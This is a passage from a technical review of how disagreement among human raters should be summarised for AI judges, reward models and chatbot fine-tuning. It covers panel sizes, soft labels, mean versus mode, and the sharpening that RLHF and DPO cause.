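The last row adds up to more than 100% because raters can accept both labels. The second row isn't enough to work it out, because that row would be the same if 60% of raters were certain that the comment was toxic and 40% were certain that it wasn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can recover the underlying opinions from forced choices only if they tell raters what to do when several options apply, for example to choose "maybe".

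Forcing raters' answers to add up to 100% afterwards can again hide whether individual raters accepted several answers or different raters chose different ones. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), raters looked at images of digits and answered yes, no or unsure for each of the ten digits. The researchers turned each rater's answers into a distribution and averaged these distributions. If every rater says yes to both 1 and 7, and each yes gets equal weight, the average is 50–50. It is also 50–50 if half the raters see only a 1 and the other half see only a 7. The researchers separately record how often raters were unsure, but that record would not show that a rater had confidently accepted two digits.

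Guerdan and colleagues tested whether the form of the question affects which AI judge looks best. They had eight commercial language models judge items in 11 rating tasks, both by picking one option and by marking all that applied. The human ratings were all forced choices, so they simulated how the raters would have marked all that applied. They assumed a fixed chance that a rater who had picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one, and varied this chance over the range they had measured in the AI judges.

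On the toxicity task, Claude Sonnet 3.5 agreed most with the human raters' forced choices, and Mistral Small ranked seventh out of eight judges. Mistral Small ranked first when judges were compared against the simulated full answers. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching the human raters' decisions about which comments to block.

The way ratings were aggregated mattered as well as the way the question was asked. When only forced choices were available, comparing the judge's top label with the raters' top label led to poor choices of judge, even if few raters would have accepted both options. Using the KL divergence from the raters' full distribution to the judge's did almost as well as using the full answers, until the assumed chance of accepting the second option reached about 20% to 30%. Beyond that, comparing the shares of raters who accept each option worked best.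 Developers would not need to repeat all their data collection. With 100 items rated in both formats, the researchers could estimate the missing answers for the rest and choose judges nearly as well.

This is good evidence that the ranking of AI judges can depend on the form of the question, but weaker evidence of how often it does, since no human raters marked all the options that applied. The simulation also assumes that a rater is equally likely to accept the second option for every item in a task, when some comments are surely more ambiguous than others. And the rankings did not always change. On one of the language inference tasks, the same judge ranked first on a standard measure of agreement and on a direct test of how well the judges estimated the share of positive items.

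### Turning a distribution into a decision

A moderator has to publish an answer or block it, and a prediction that 40% of raters will object doesn't determine which. Someone still has to apply a rule to the prediction. If that rule is a majority vote, the result is a hard label, which could have been predicted directly with less effort.

Developers who keep the distribution can choose the decision rule later and state it explicitly. For the ten raters, a rule that publishes answers with a mean or median of at least 5 would publish this one, while a rule that blocks answers if at least 30% of raters score them below 4 would block it. Developers could apply either rule to the same predicted distribution without retraining the model, but could apply neither if they had trained it on the label "acceptable" instead.

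For example, the competition Sorensen and Choi entered also asked for a single prediction of each rater's answer. They submitted the most probable label where the score counted wrong labels, and the median of the predicted distribution where the score measured distance on a scale.

A moderator can also set the rule by how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that showing an answer to someone who finds it toxic is four times as bad as withholding it from someone who doesn't. If a share p of users would find it toxic, the expected harm is 4p from showing it and 1 − p from withholding it. The moderator should therefore block it when p is above 20%. The operator of a children's website might consider the first mistake twenty times as bad, which would lower the threshold to about 5%. Guerdan and colleagues similarly argue that whoever uses an AI judge should set the threshold because they, unlike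 the raters, know what the judgement is for.

This reply works less well for training a chatbot. The usual training methods need one score for each answer, so developers have to choose a summary, such as the mean or a low quantile, before training, and retrain the model if they change their minds. Keeping the distribution doesn't guarantee that the choice stays open either, because software that reports the most probable label by default brings back the majority vote without anyone having argued for it. Bachmann and colleagues point out that training objectives and metrics can build in trade-offs between competing goals, such as accuracy and safety, and they want the people affected to have a say in those trade-offs.

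A rule that depends on a small share of raters also needs an accurate estimate of that share. If a panel has ten raters and the rule blocks any answer that 10% of them reject, a single rater can block an answer.

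## Can a few raters, or an AI judge, supply the distribution?

A soft label from a small panel is a rough estimate of what a population thinks. Suppose 60% of people would approve an answer. A panel of three, drawn at random, returns the wrong majority whenever two or more of its members disapprove, which has a probability of

0.4³ + 3 × 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.352

If 60% of people approve, most of a randomly chosen panel of five will disapprove about 32% of the time, and it takes about 65 raters to bring that figure down to 5%. Small panels are much more reliable when opinion is lopsided. If 90% of people approve, most of a panel of three will disapprove only 3% of the time.

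The share is harder to estimate than the majority. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share and n is the number of raters. With p at 60% and five raters, the standard error is 0.22, so the sample could easily give 40% or 80%. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 90 raters. A small panel can also miss the disagreement, since three raters will be unanimous 28% of the time on a question that splits the population 60–40.

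Panels of three to five raters are nonetheless standard. *Thesis Proposal* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) traces this practice to research on training data, where a model can average out errors over many examples, and argues that it doesn't suit evaluation.

### More answers or more raters per answer?

A developer who can afford 1,000 judgements could buy one on each of 1,000 answers or ten on each of 100. The first plan is better for estimating average approval. With N answers and K raters on each, and different raters every time, the variance of the estimate is

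(variance between answers) / N + (variance between raters on one answer) / (N × K)

N × K is 1,000 under both plans, so they differ only in the first term, which shrinks as N grows. If average approval is 60% and approval rates vary across answers with a standard deviation of 20 points, the typical error is 1.5 points with one rater per answer and 2.4 points with ten.

The same logic applies to ranking systems by their average quality. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that collected one rating per document with studies that collected two ratings on half as many documents. Collecting one rating per document consistently gave more stable rankings.

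The advice changes when the score compares distributions answer by answer, because sampling errors no longer cancel. A share that is 20 points too high adds as much to the measured distance as one that is 20 points too low. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a panel of raters and two models in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* One model's responses followed the same distribution as the raters', and the other's followed a slightly distorted version, so the first should score better on a good test. For many common metrics, five to ten responses per item were too few to show the difference reliably.

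Later work extended the simulation to categorical labels. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one metric, almost always with more than ten raters per item. The best split between items and raters depended on the metric. For toxicity labels, Pandita and Homan report that comparing majority votes needed 2,500 judgements and worked best with one rater per comment, while comparing full distributions needed only 1,000 and worked best with 120.

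But 1,000 judgements at 120 per comment cover only eight comments. Eight can be enough in the simulation because the distortion affects the weaker model's responses on every item, but real models tend to fail on particular kinds of request, and a test with eight items would miss most of those. The simulations also draw as many responses from each model as from the panel, so part of the benefit of a larger K comes from sampling the models more often, which is far cheaper than hiring raters. There is a strong case for using more than five raters when the target is a distribution, but only a weak one for using a hundred raters on a handful of items.

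These calculations also assume that every judgement comes from a different rater, but in practice the same people judge many items. If raters' approval rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average from a fixed panel of five will typically be off by 15/√5, or about 7 points. Having the same five people judge more answers does not reduce this error.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured the consequences by resampling real datasets. In one dataset, the same raters had labelled comments in batches of 20. When the resampling took those batches into account, the number of judgements needed to compare models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. In a set of safety ratings where all 123 raters had judged all 350 conversations, keeping track of which rater gave each rating increased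 the best panel size for comparing distributions from 40 to 100.

### How well models predict a panel

Few developers can pay for 90 raters per answer, so a model that predicts the distribution would be valuable. The 2025 Learning With Disagreements competition tested such models on four datasets. Leonardelli and colleagues received predictions from 15 teams. One track was for predicting each item's soft label, and the other was for predicting each rater's own label. Sorensen and Choi's system, which puts a rater's past judgements in the prompt, came first overall in both tracks.

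| Task | Soft-label distance, winner | Baseline | Per-rater error, winner | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, scale of 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Irony, yes or no | 0.42 | 0.52 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Paraphrase, scale of −5 to 5 | 1.20 | 3.23 | 11.9% | 36.2% |
| Inference, three labels | 0.45 | 0.60 | 27.0% | 34.5% |

The baseline gives every item the same prediction, based on what was most frequent in the training data. Per-rater error is the share of wrong labels or, for the two scales, the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings as a percentage of the scale's length.

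The gains were largest on paraphrase, where the same four people had rated every item and explained their ratings. A much smaller model from another team, called twinhter, did better than the winner on paraphrase and inference, with per-rater errors of 8.0% and 12.4%. The top three teams all used the explanations. These are favourable conditions, and each of the two test sets had only 50 items.

Irony was the hardest task, with 506 raters and nine languages. Only the winning system significantly beat the baseline at predicting individual raters. The winning system's soft labels differed from the panel's share by 21 points on average, compared with 26 for the baseline.

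Part of that 21-point miss comes from the small panels. When the true share is between 60% and 90%, even a perfect prediction of it would differ from the share in a panel of five by 12 to 17 points on average. A system that knows who is on the panel can do better by predicting those five people's answers, but that doesn't help a developer who wants to know what everyone else thinks. One team, PromotionGo, tied statistically with the winner on irony soft labels without using the raters' identities. It trained directly on the distance that the competition used.

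Past judgements were the most useful information about a rater. In the winning system, they accounted for large gains, while age, gender and other demographic details added almost nothing. Some smaller models benefited from demographics, especially nationality and ethnicity.

The systems also tended to miss disagreement on items that look simple. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, which describes the runner-up, gives the example of a post reminiscing about when a few small coins could last a day, followed by the reply "How old are you?" More than half of the raters found the reply ironic. The researchers report that their models often predicted unanimity in such cases.

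### Does reasoning help?

Developers often have no past judgements to put in a prompt. Ni and colleagues tested language models without them on hate speech, three emotion tasks and preferences between chatbot responses. They compared ordinary chat models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, against models trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics.

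On items where at least a third of the raters had dissented, step-by-step prompting brought the chat models' predicted shares closer to the real ones in 70% of 50 matched comparisons. Models trained to reason did worse on the same items, beating chat models in only 18% of comparisons. Having them reason for longer rarely helped.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the labelling guidelines and assumed everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model considered people from different backgrounds. Training on problems with one right answer may encourage the reasoning model's assumption.

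Neither kind of model did well in absolute terms. On every contested item, between a third and a half of raters were in the minority, so someone who always guessed 50% would never be off by more than 17 points. The models' average errors ranged from about 19 to 29 points, depending on the task and the prompt. The comparison is a little unfair, since the models weren't told that all the items were contested, but errors this large mean that they often predicted a clear majority where there was none.

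On randomly chosen items the two kinds of model were more evenly matched. Small models trained on thousands of human labels beat the best large models on most of the emotion measures, but on chatbot preferences, the task closest to ordinary AI feedback, their predicted variance had almost no correlation with the actual variance. The best correlation on that task was only 0.23. The language models in this study date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

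### Predicting which items divide people

An easier goal is to find the items that need a bigger panel. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained small models to predict the variance of ratings from the text alone. Predicted and observed variance correlated at about 0.3 to 0.45 across collections of offensive, hateful and toxic language. Choosing items by predicted variance would therefore work better than choosing them at random, but it would still miss many divisive items.

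Variance is also a poor guide to whether raters form camps, because one extreme rating can dominate it. Zhang and Çöltekin therefore propose an Opposition Index. They divide the scale into low, middle and high ratings and calculate

Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

where each P is the share of raters in that part of the scale. The index is 1 when half the raters are at each end and 0 when either end is empty. If ratings up to 3 count as low and ratings from 7 up count as high, the ten raters from the earlier sections have an index of 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8.

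Three sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 4, with 2 as the middle, show how the two measures differ:

| Ratings | Variance | Opposition Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 0.64 |

The index ranks the 3–2 split above the lone dissenter, while variance reverses that order. But the index also gives a high score to the last set, whose ratings are spread evenly rather than split into camps. It works with panels too small for a density estimate, although it sometimes scores ordinary scatter as opposition.

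The models distinguished items with no opposition from items with some, but they predicted only about 0.4 for items with an index near 1. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest several causes, including the rarity of such items, noise, and differences between raters that the text doesn't reveal. The noise could be substantial. An item that divides the population 80–20 has a true index of 0.4, yet about a quarter of panels of five would split 3–2 on it and produce an index of 0.8. A model that correctly predicted the population's index would be wrong about those panels.

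### Estimating opinion with personas

Another approach uses a language model to simulate respondents. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how a country would answer a survey question without using any survey answers. A language model first picks the relevant attributes, which always include age and gender and may include education, religion and ethnicity. The method combines these into groups and drops implausible combinations. For each remaining group, a model writes a persona and several perspectives that people in the group might hold. A model then predicts an answer distribution from each perspective, and the method averages these distributions within each group and then across groups.

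Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 country-question pairs, and on a subset about health. The method reduced the distance from the real survey distributions by 8.4% to 26.4%, depending on the model and the test set, compared with Modular Pluralism, an earlier method that uses one fine-tuned model per broad community. In a check with one model, using a single perspective per group instead of several raised the distance from 0.21 to 0.31.

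The error is still large. On the full test, the distance fell from 0.33–0.36 to 0.27–0.29, and a distance that size is about the gap between a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split. Weighting groups equally also worked better than weighting them by population. Population weights should give the better estimate if the predictions for each group are accurate, but Wu and colleagues found that larger groups tended to have larger errors. The method therefore gets closer to a country's overall distribution partly by giving less weight to the groups it predicts worst.

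Fine-tuning models on real survey answers to 730 other questions did better than personas with one model, reaching a distance of 0.22 against 0.29, but worse with the other three. Wu and colleagues warn that their estimates should not replace surveys or consultation with the people affected, and that the personas can reproduce stereotypes. The test also covers opinions on public questions, so it is only indirect evidence about how people would rate a chatbot's answers.

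### Agreement among AI judges

Scores from several AI judges can't be assumed to match those of a human panel. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with people on two benchmarks in Indian languages. In one, 14 AI judges scored health advice for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The standard deviation of the median judge's scores was only 45% of that of the human scores.

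This figure measures how much scores vary from one answer to another, not how much people disagree about a single answer. A judge with a narrow spread gives good and bad answers similar scores. That makes it harder to set a threshold, but it doesn't by itself mean the judge underestimates disagreement.

Widening the spread is easy and does little to improve the correlation with human scores. When the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on human ratings, the spread grew from 32% of the human figure to slightly above 100%, but the correlation only rose from 0.08 to 0.13.

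On the second benchmark, three people had rated each answer separately, so Mukherjee and colleagues could compare the agreement between two people, between two of five AI judges, and between a judge and a person:

| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

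These figures are correlations. On the task quality rubric, which has checkable requirements, a judge agrees with a person almost as well as another person does. On the other two rubrics, judges agree with each other about as much as people do, but they agree with people much less. A developer who looked only at agreement between judges would miss this difference. The gap was wider still when judges compared pairs of health answers, where their agreement beyond chance was 0.45 with each other and 0.13 with people.

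Averaging more AI judges helps up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues used the average of two people's scores as a reference and tested how well judges, or a third person, matched it. For linguistic acceptability, their results imply a correlation of about 0.25 for one judge, 0.38 for the average of five, and 0.40 for an unlimited number of similar judges. The third person reached 0.43. They stress that no number of judges would match the third person, which fits the earlier evidence on shared errors, but the remaining gap is small. The average of five judges predicted the human average nearly as well as one extra person did, but it provides much less information about how far individuals depart from that average.

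### What an AI judge can stand in for

*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) measures how much an AI judge can add to human labels. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how 100 people had labelled each of 3,113 pairs of sentences. The label distributions from two random halves of those people differed by a Manhattan distance of 0.158 on average, and the model's predictions were off by about three times as much. Lail estimated that each prediction deserved about as much weight as five human labels.

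If the judge predicts 80% approval and six of ten raters approve, the combined estimate is

(5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.6) / (5 + 10) = 67%

The judge could therefore roughly replace a panel of five on this task, which would help a developer who otherwise had no labels. But a panel of five has a standard error of 22 points on a 60–40 question, and a developer who needs to know the share to within 10 points would still have to recruit about 85 people. The number of raters the judge can replace would also have to be measured again for each new task, which requires some items with many human labels.

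The judge's stated confidence cannot replace that measurement. It averaged above 90 out of 100 on these sentence pairs. In a separate test, Lail asked the judge to predict rolls of loaded three-sided dice. Its confidence averaged 91 when it was given no description of the die, and fell below 1 when it was told only that the die was weighted, although its predictions were about equally poor in both cases.

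A judge can still help decide where human labels should go. Lail ranked items by how much another label was likely to improve the combined estimate, and sent the top tenth to human raters. This removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which also sends raters to items where people are known to disagree. Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked almost as well and needs no model, so the judge added little.

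Zhang and Çöltekin recommend more raters for divisive items, which seems to conflict with Lail's advice, but both can be right. Estimating the split on a 50–50 item takes nearly three times as many raters as on a 90–10 item for the same precision. Once the item has that many, further labels add little, however much people disagree.

An AI judge can therefore reasonably stand in for human raters on checkable requirements and give a rough first estimate elsewhere. It is a poor basis for a rule that depends on a minority's share, such as blocking any answer that 20% of users would find toxic. An error of 20 percentage points could reduce that estimated share to zero, and agreement from more AI judges would not show that the estimate was right.

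## Which summary gives better results in experiments?

Each summary has an advantage in tests that use its own loss. For example, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh found that soft labels beat majority labels on photographs, but they measured how closely the predictions matched the share of raters who chose each label. Experiments are more informative when they measure success against something other than the competing summaries.

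### Five versions of the same ratings

Ali and colleagues ran such an experiment on chatbot training. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rate five AI responses on toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Their comparison of summaries used only the 5,475 toxicity ratings, which covered 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

The researchers made five versions of the ratings and used each one to fine-tune seven open "uncensored" models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and lacked the usual safety training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), with the less toxic response in each pair as the chosen one. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1. The last column of the table gives the average drop in this score after fine-tuning.

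| Version of the ratings | Toxicity labels | Drop in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 5,475 | 0.242 |
| Average, rounded to a point on the scale | 1,761 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | 0.158 |
| One rater per response | 1,761 | 0.146 |
| Unanimous responses only | about 260 | 0.039 |

The label counts follow from the study's design and from its finding that raters disagreed in about 85% of cases. The paper does not give the number of training pairs in each version.

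Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers should treat disagreement as useful information rather than noise. But averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it removes all record of disagreement from the labels.

The version with one rater per response is a useful control because its labels, like Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's randomly drawn ones, have on average the same distribution as the full set. It still did worse than the full set by 0.096, probably because it had a third as many labels. That gap is larger than the 0.084 between keeping every rating and majority voting, so the extra labels alone could explain the advantage of keeping every rating.

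The small panels probably explain why averaging beat majority voting. The number of labels can't, since both versions had one label per response. "Majority vote" in this study means the most common rating, with ties broken at random. If three raters give 1, 4 and 5, all three ratings tie, and the label is the opinion of a rater picked at random. Three raters would all give different ratings on 48% of responses if ratings were spread evenly over the five points. With two raters, every disagreement is a tie. It is therefore not surprising that majority voting did little better than using one rater.

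The average of 1, 4 and 5 is 3.33, which rounds to 3. No rater gave a 3, but that label uses all three ratings. The experiment is good evidence against using the unsmoothed mode of three ratings. It provides much less evidence about the mode of a large panel, or about mean shift, which with a radius of 1 would have grouped the 4 and the 5 and returned 4.5.

The result for unanimous responses is the hardest to interpret because only about 260 responses qualified. Both responses in a training pair need a label, so the number of usable pairs may have fallen even further. A fair test would cut all five versions to the same size.

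Ali and colleagues also tested how much detail each rating needs. When they kept every rater but merged the five points on the scale into three, toxicity fell by 0.225 instead of 0.242. With only two points, and neutral ratings thrown out, it fell by 0.198. In this dataset, even the two-point ratings from every rater did better than majority labels on the full scale, although the two-point version also had the benefit of more labels.

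### Is lower toxicity a better result?

A chatbot that refused every request would have a very low toxicity score, whatever the raters thought of its refusals. In another of Ali and colleagues' experiments, models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. If lower toxicity meant a better summary, developers could improve theirs by leaving out men's ratings. To measure fidelity, the researchers would have had to ask raters from the same population to judge the fine-tuned models' answers.

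The scores also came from an AI judge, GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time on average across toxicity and emotional awareness. Because the same judge scored every version, a tendency to score everything too harshly would mostly cancel out of the comparison, but a tendency to favour evasive answers would still bias it if some versions made the models more evasive.

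Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote had no clear side effect on general knowledge. On 1,000 exam-style questions, four of the seven models scored higher with every rating kept, and the other three scored lower.

The training method mattered at least as much as the choice between keeping every rating and taking a majority vote. On a dataset that combined toxicity with emotional awareness, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159. Group relative policy optimisation, which has the model write several answers and rewards those that score above the group's average, reduced it by 0.020.

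### Soft labels in a reward model

If three raters per response are much better than one, a reward model should also benefit from several raters per comparison. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ResponseRank* with the MultiPref dataset, which has four raters for each comparison. They compared a baseline Bradley–Terry model, trained on one randomly chosen rater's preference per pair, with models trained on a target probability that used all four raters.

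To calculate the target, they counted a clear preference for answer A as 1 and a slight preference as 0.5, with preferences for B as negative numbers. If three raters clearly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the average is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625. The target probability for A is then

0.5 + 0.625 / 2 = 81%

This differs slightly from a soft label as defined earlier, because the share of raters who chose A is 75%. If four raters each slightly preferred A, the target would be 75% even though the vote was unanimous.

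Kaufmann and colleagues tried two versions. The first assigned the probability to whichever answer the randomly chosen rater preferred, even if the other three raters disagreed. It scored 0.2 percentage points above the baseline on new MultiPref comparisons and 0.5 points above on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the RewardBench test. The second assigned it to the answer the panel favoured, and scored 0.3 points above the baseline on MultiPref and 0.4 points below on RewardBench 2. None of these differences was statistically significant over 30 training runs.

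The baseline's votes were chosen at random, so it was already being trained to match the distribution, and this result doesn't show that the distribution is a bad target. Using all four raters mainly reduces noise, and with nearly 6,000 training comparisons much of the noise may have averaged out anyway. Ali and colleagues had only 1,761 responses, which may be why extra raters helped more in their experiment.

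The tests also gave little credit for predicting how divided the raters were. The MultiPref test labels are majority votes with ties removed, and RewardBench 2 mostly checks whether a model prefers the answer the benchmark's creators marked as better.

The agreement scores did help when Kaufmann and colleagues used them only to rank comparisons. Their method sorts comparisons into groups of four or five and trains the reward model to produce larger score gaps where raters agreed more, without specifying how large any gap should be. It beat the baseline by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2 and needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the baseline's final score. The gain depended on the information in the agreement scores, since ranking pairs of comparisons at random instead gave a score 4.9 points below the baseline.

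They also ranked comparisons by how long raters took to decide, on the theory that people choose faster when they feel strongly. This ranking scored 5.4 points below the baseline. MultiPref raters also had to answer further questions and justify their choices, so their recorded times included much more than the decision.

A reward model can be more accurate without representing disagreement better, as with the anchored reward models discussed earlier. Like the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking method gives similar scores to two answers that divide the raters.

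### Labels that follow no single rater's rule

Developers can also use raters' judgements without training, by putting labelled examples in a prompt. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) gave six language models 45 texts labelled with the emotions or moral concerns they expressed, then had the models label new texts. The example texts stayed the same, but their labels came either from one rater or from the panel's combined judgement, which was largely a majority vote.

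The researchers scored each prediction against labels from the same source as the examples. They ranked the combined labels and those of five or six individual raters by how well the models predicted them. The combined labels ranked in the lower half for 11 of the 12 pairings of model and dataset.

Their explanation is that combined labels are inconsistent, because different raters win the vote on different texts. For example, one rater applied the label "authority" to almost any text that mentioned an authority figure. In 11 of 12 tests, models predicted this rater's use of "authority" better after seeing the rater's labels than after seeing prompts that paired texts and labels at random. In a majority vote, this rater's reading wins only when enough others share it, so the combined labels would include "authority" for some of these texts and not for others, with nothing in the texts to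 explain the difference.

The models also tended to do better on raters who were less like the panel as a whole. Of 24 trends the researchers calculated for predictions without written reasoning, 17 pointed in this direction, but only six of those were statistically significant.

These results show that combined labels can be hard to predict, but that doesn't make them bad summaries. A rater who gave every text the same label would be the easiest to predict. The tests were small, with at most 100 texts for each group of raters. Chochlakis and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and the results for emotions were unclear when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

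There is also direct evidence that models can learn combined labels, since a much smaller model trained on them beat all six prompted language models. Forty-five examples may be too few to reveal the pattern in a panel's votes. Chochlakis and colleagues accept that other factors, such as task difficulty, also explain much of the language models' poor performance.

### The mean and the mode of an AI judge's scores

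The same choice between mean and mode arises with a single AI judge. Before a language model prints a score from 1 to 9, it calculates a probability for each score. Most developers keep only the most likely score, which is the mode of the judge's distribution. They could instead multiply each score by its probability and add up the results, which gives the mean.

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the mean and the mode on four AI judges, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used RewardBench and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with human judgements of the answers. The mean picked the better answer more often than the mode in 92 of 120 combinations of judge, prompt and question type.

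| Judge scoring answers one at a time, without written reasoning | Accuracy of mode | Accuracy of mean |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Most of this advantage comes from pairs where the modes tie. Suppose a judge gives answer A an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and gives answer B an 8 with 60% probability and a 5 with 40%. Both modes are 8, so the judge appears to have no preference, but the means are 8.4 and 6.8. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and comparing means gave the right answer in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking these ties adds about 0.17 × (72 − 50) = 3.7 points, nearly all of the 4-point gap. On the other pairs, the two methods were almost equally accurate.

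A finer scale reduced ties for the mean but not for the mode. When Wang and colleagues switched to a scale from 1 to 99, the share of means that tied, after rounding to whole numbers, fell from 16% to 3%, while the share of GPT-4o's modes that tied rose to 20%. Language models put extra probability on round numbers, which creates spikes at multiples of 5, and the highest spike is a poor guide to where most of the probability lies. A smoothed mode might have done better, but the researchers didn't include one among the eight methods they compared.

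The mean's small advantage over the other continuous methods is less certain. Subtracting a penalty for the chance of a low score raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench from 88.0% to 88.4%.

### What written reasoning does to the spread

Developers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score. Wang and colleagues found that this narrowed the judge's distribution over scores. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for single answers was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. The score mostly follows from the one explanation the judge has written. A different explanation might have led to a different score, but the probabilities no longer reflect that possibility.

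The mean is less useful when there is less spread. When the judges scored answers one at a time, removing the explanation raised the mean's accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points on average and the mode's by 1.4. Explanations still helped small judges choose directly between two answers. One of these judges, Prometheus 2, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench without an explanation.

These judges date from 2024, and the researchers tried only one way of asking for an explanation in each setting. They did not test whether averaging the scores from several explanations would restore the lost spread.

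### One judge's doubt and many people's disagreement

An AI judge's distribution describes one model's uncertainty, not disagreement in a population. The distribution may be wide when the question is whether a piece of code works, even if every programmer would give the same answer, and it may be narrow on a question that divides people. The 92 wins for the mean are therefore evidence about how to read an AI judge's output, but only weak evidence about how to summarise the ratings of ten people.

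The accuracy test on MT-Bench also left out the cases in which people disagreed. It used only the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons where the human judgements were unanimous and no one called a tie. But 853 of the 1,814 comparisons had just one human judge, so as many as three-quarters of the unanimous cases may have been one person's opinion.

A second measure did include the contested comparisons. Wang and colleagues averaged the human judgements of each pair and calculated the squared error of the AI judge's prediction against that average. For GPT-4o, the error was 0.097 with the mean and 0.145 with the mode. But the mode can only predict a win, a loss or a tie, so it cannot match the average of a panel that splits two to one. Squared error also favours the mean.

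The judges' uncertainty was somewhat related to human disagreement. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's distribution and the spread of human judgements was between 0.19 and 0.27. On HelpSteer2, it was 0.36 for ratings of correctness but about zero for verbosity. However, the judges' distributions almost never showed separate groups of opinion. On the nine-point scale, adding at most 4% more probability would have been enough, on average, to remove any second peak.

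Wang and colleagues also tested whether the judge's full distribution or a single value, such as its mode or mean, was closer to the distribution of human judgements. Of the experiments here, this comes closest to directly comparing a modal summary with a distributional one. The full distribution was closer by Wasserstein distance on HelpSteer2, where people had rated answers one at a time. It brought little improvement on MT-Bench's comparisons. It did poorly against the single values on a third dataset, of preferences between HelpSteer2 answers, where the order of the answers also strongly influenced the judges.

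None of these judges had been trained on either kind of target. A direct test for chatbot training would need panels large enough to have a meaningful mode. Researchers could then train three copies of one model on the same ratings, using the mean for one, the smoothed mode for another and the full distribution for the third, and ask new raters from the same population to judge the answers.

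## Does a trained model keep the distribution it was given?

Suppose a reward model has correctly learned that 60% of raters prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. A chatbot trained on its scores could give A 60% of the time, but the usual training method makes it give A almost every time. This effect, called sharpening, can turn a target that kept every rater's judgement into something close to a majority vote.

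### How sharpening works

Training maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy of the original chatbot:

average score − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π(A) is the probability that the trained chatbot gives answer A, and π_ref(A) is the probability that the reference model gives it. The number β sets the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the β that measured how decisive raters are.

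At the best trade-off, moving a little probability from B to A gains nothing. This requires

r_A − r_B = β × [log(π(A)/π(B)) − log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))]

If a share p of raters prefers A, the Bradley–Terry score gap on the left is log(p/(1 − p)). Rearranging gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Each answer's probability is therefore proportional to its vote share raised to the power 1/β, times its reference probability. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this for both RLHF and direct preference optimisation in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*. They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the vote shares to a power between 10 and 100.

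With a 60–40 split, the odds in favour of A are 1.5 to 1. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the trained chatbot's odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. The table shows how often it gives A for other splits and values of β, with the same reference model.

| β | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% | 80% |
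| 0.5 | 52% | 69% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 98% | 99.9999% |
| 0.01 | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

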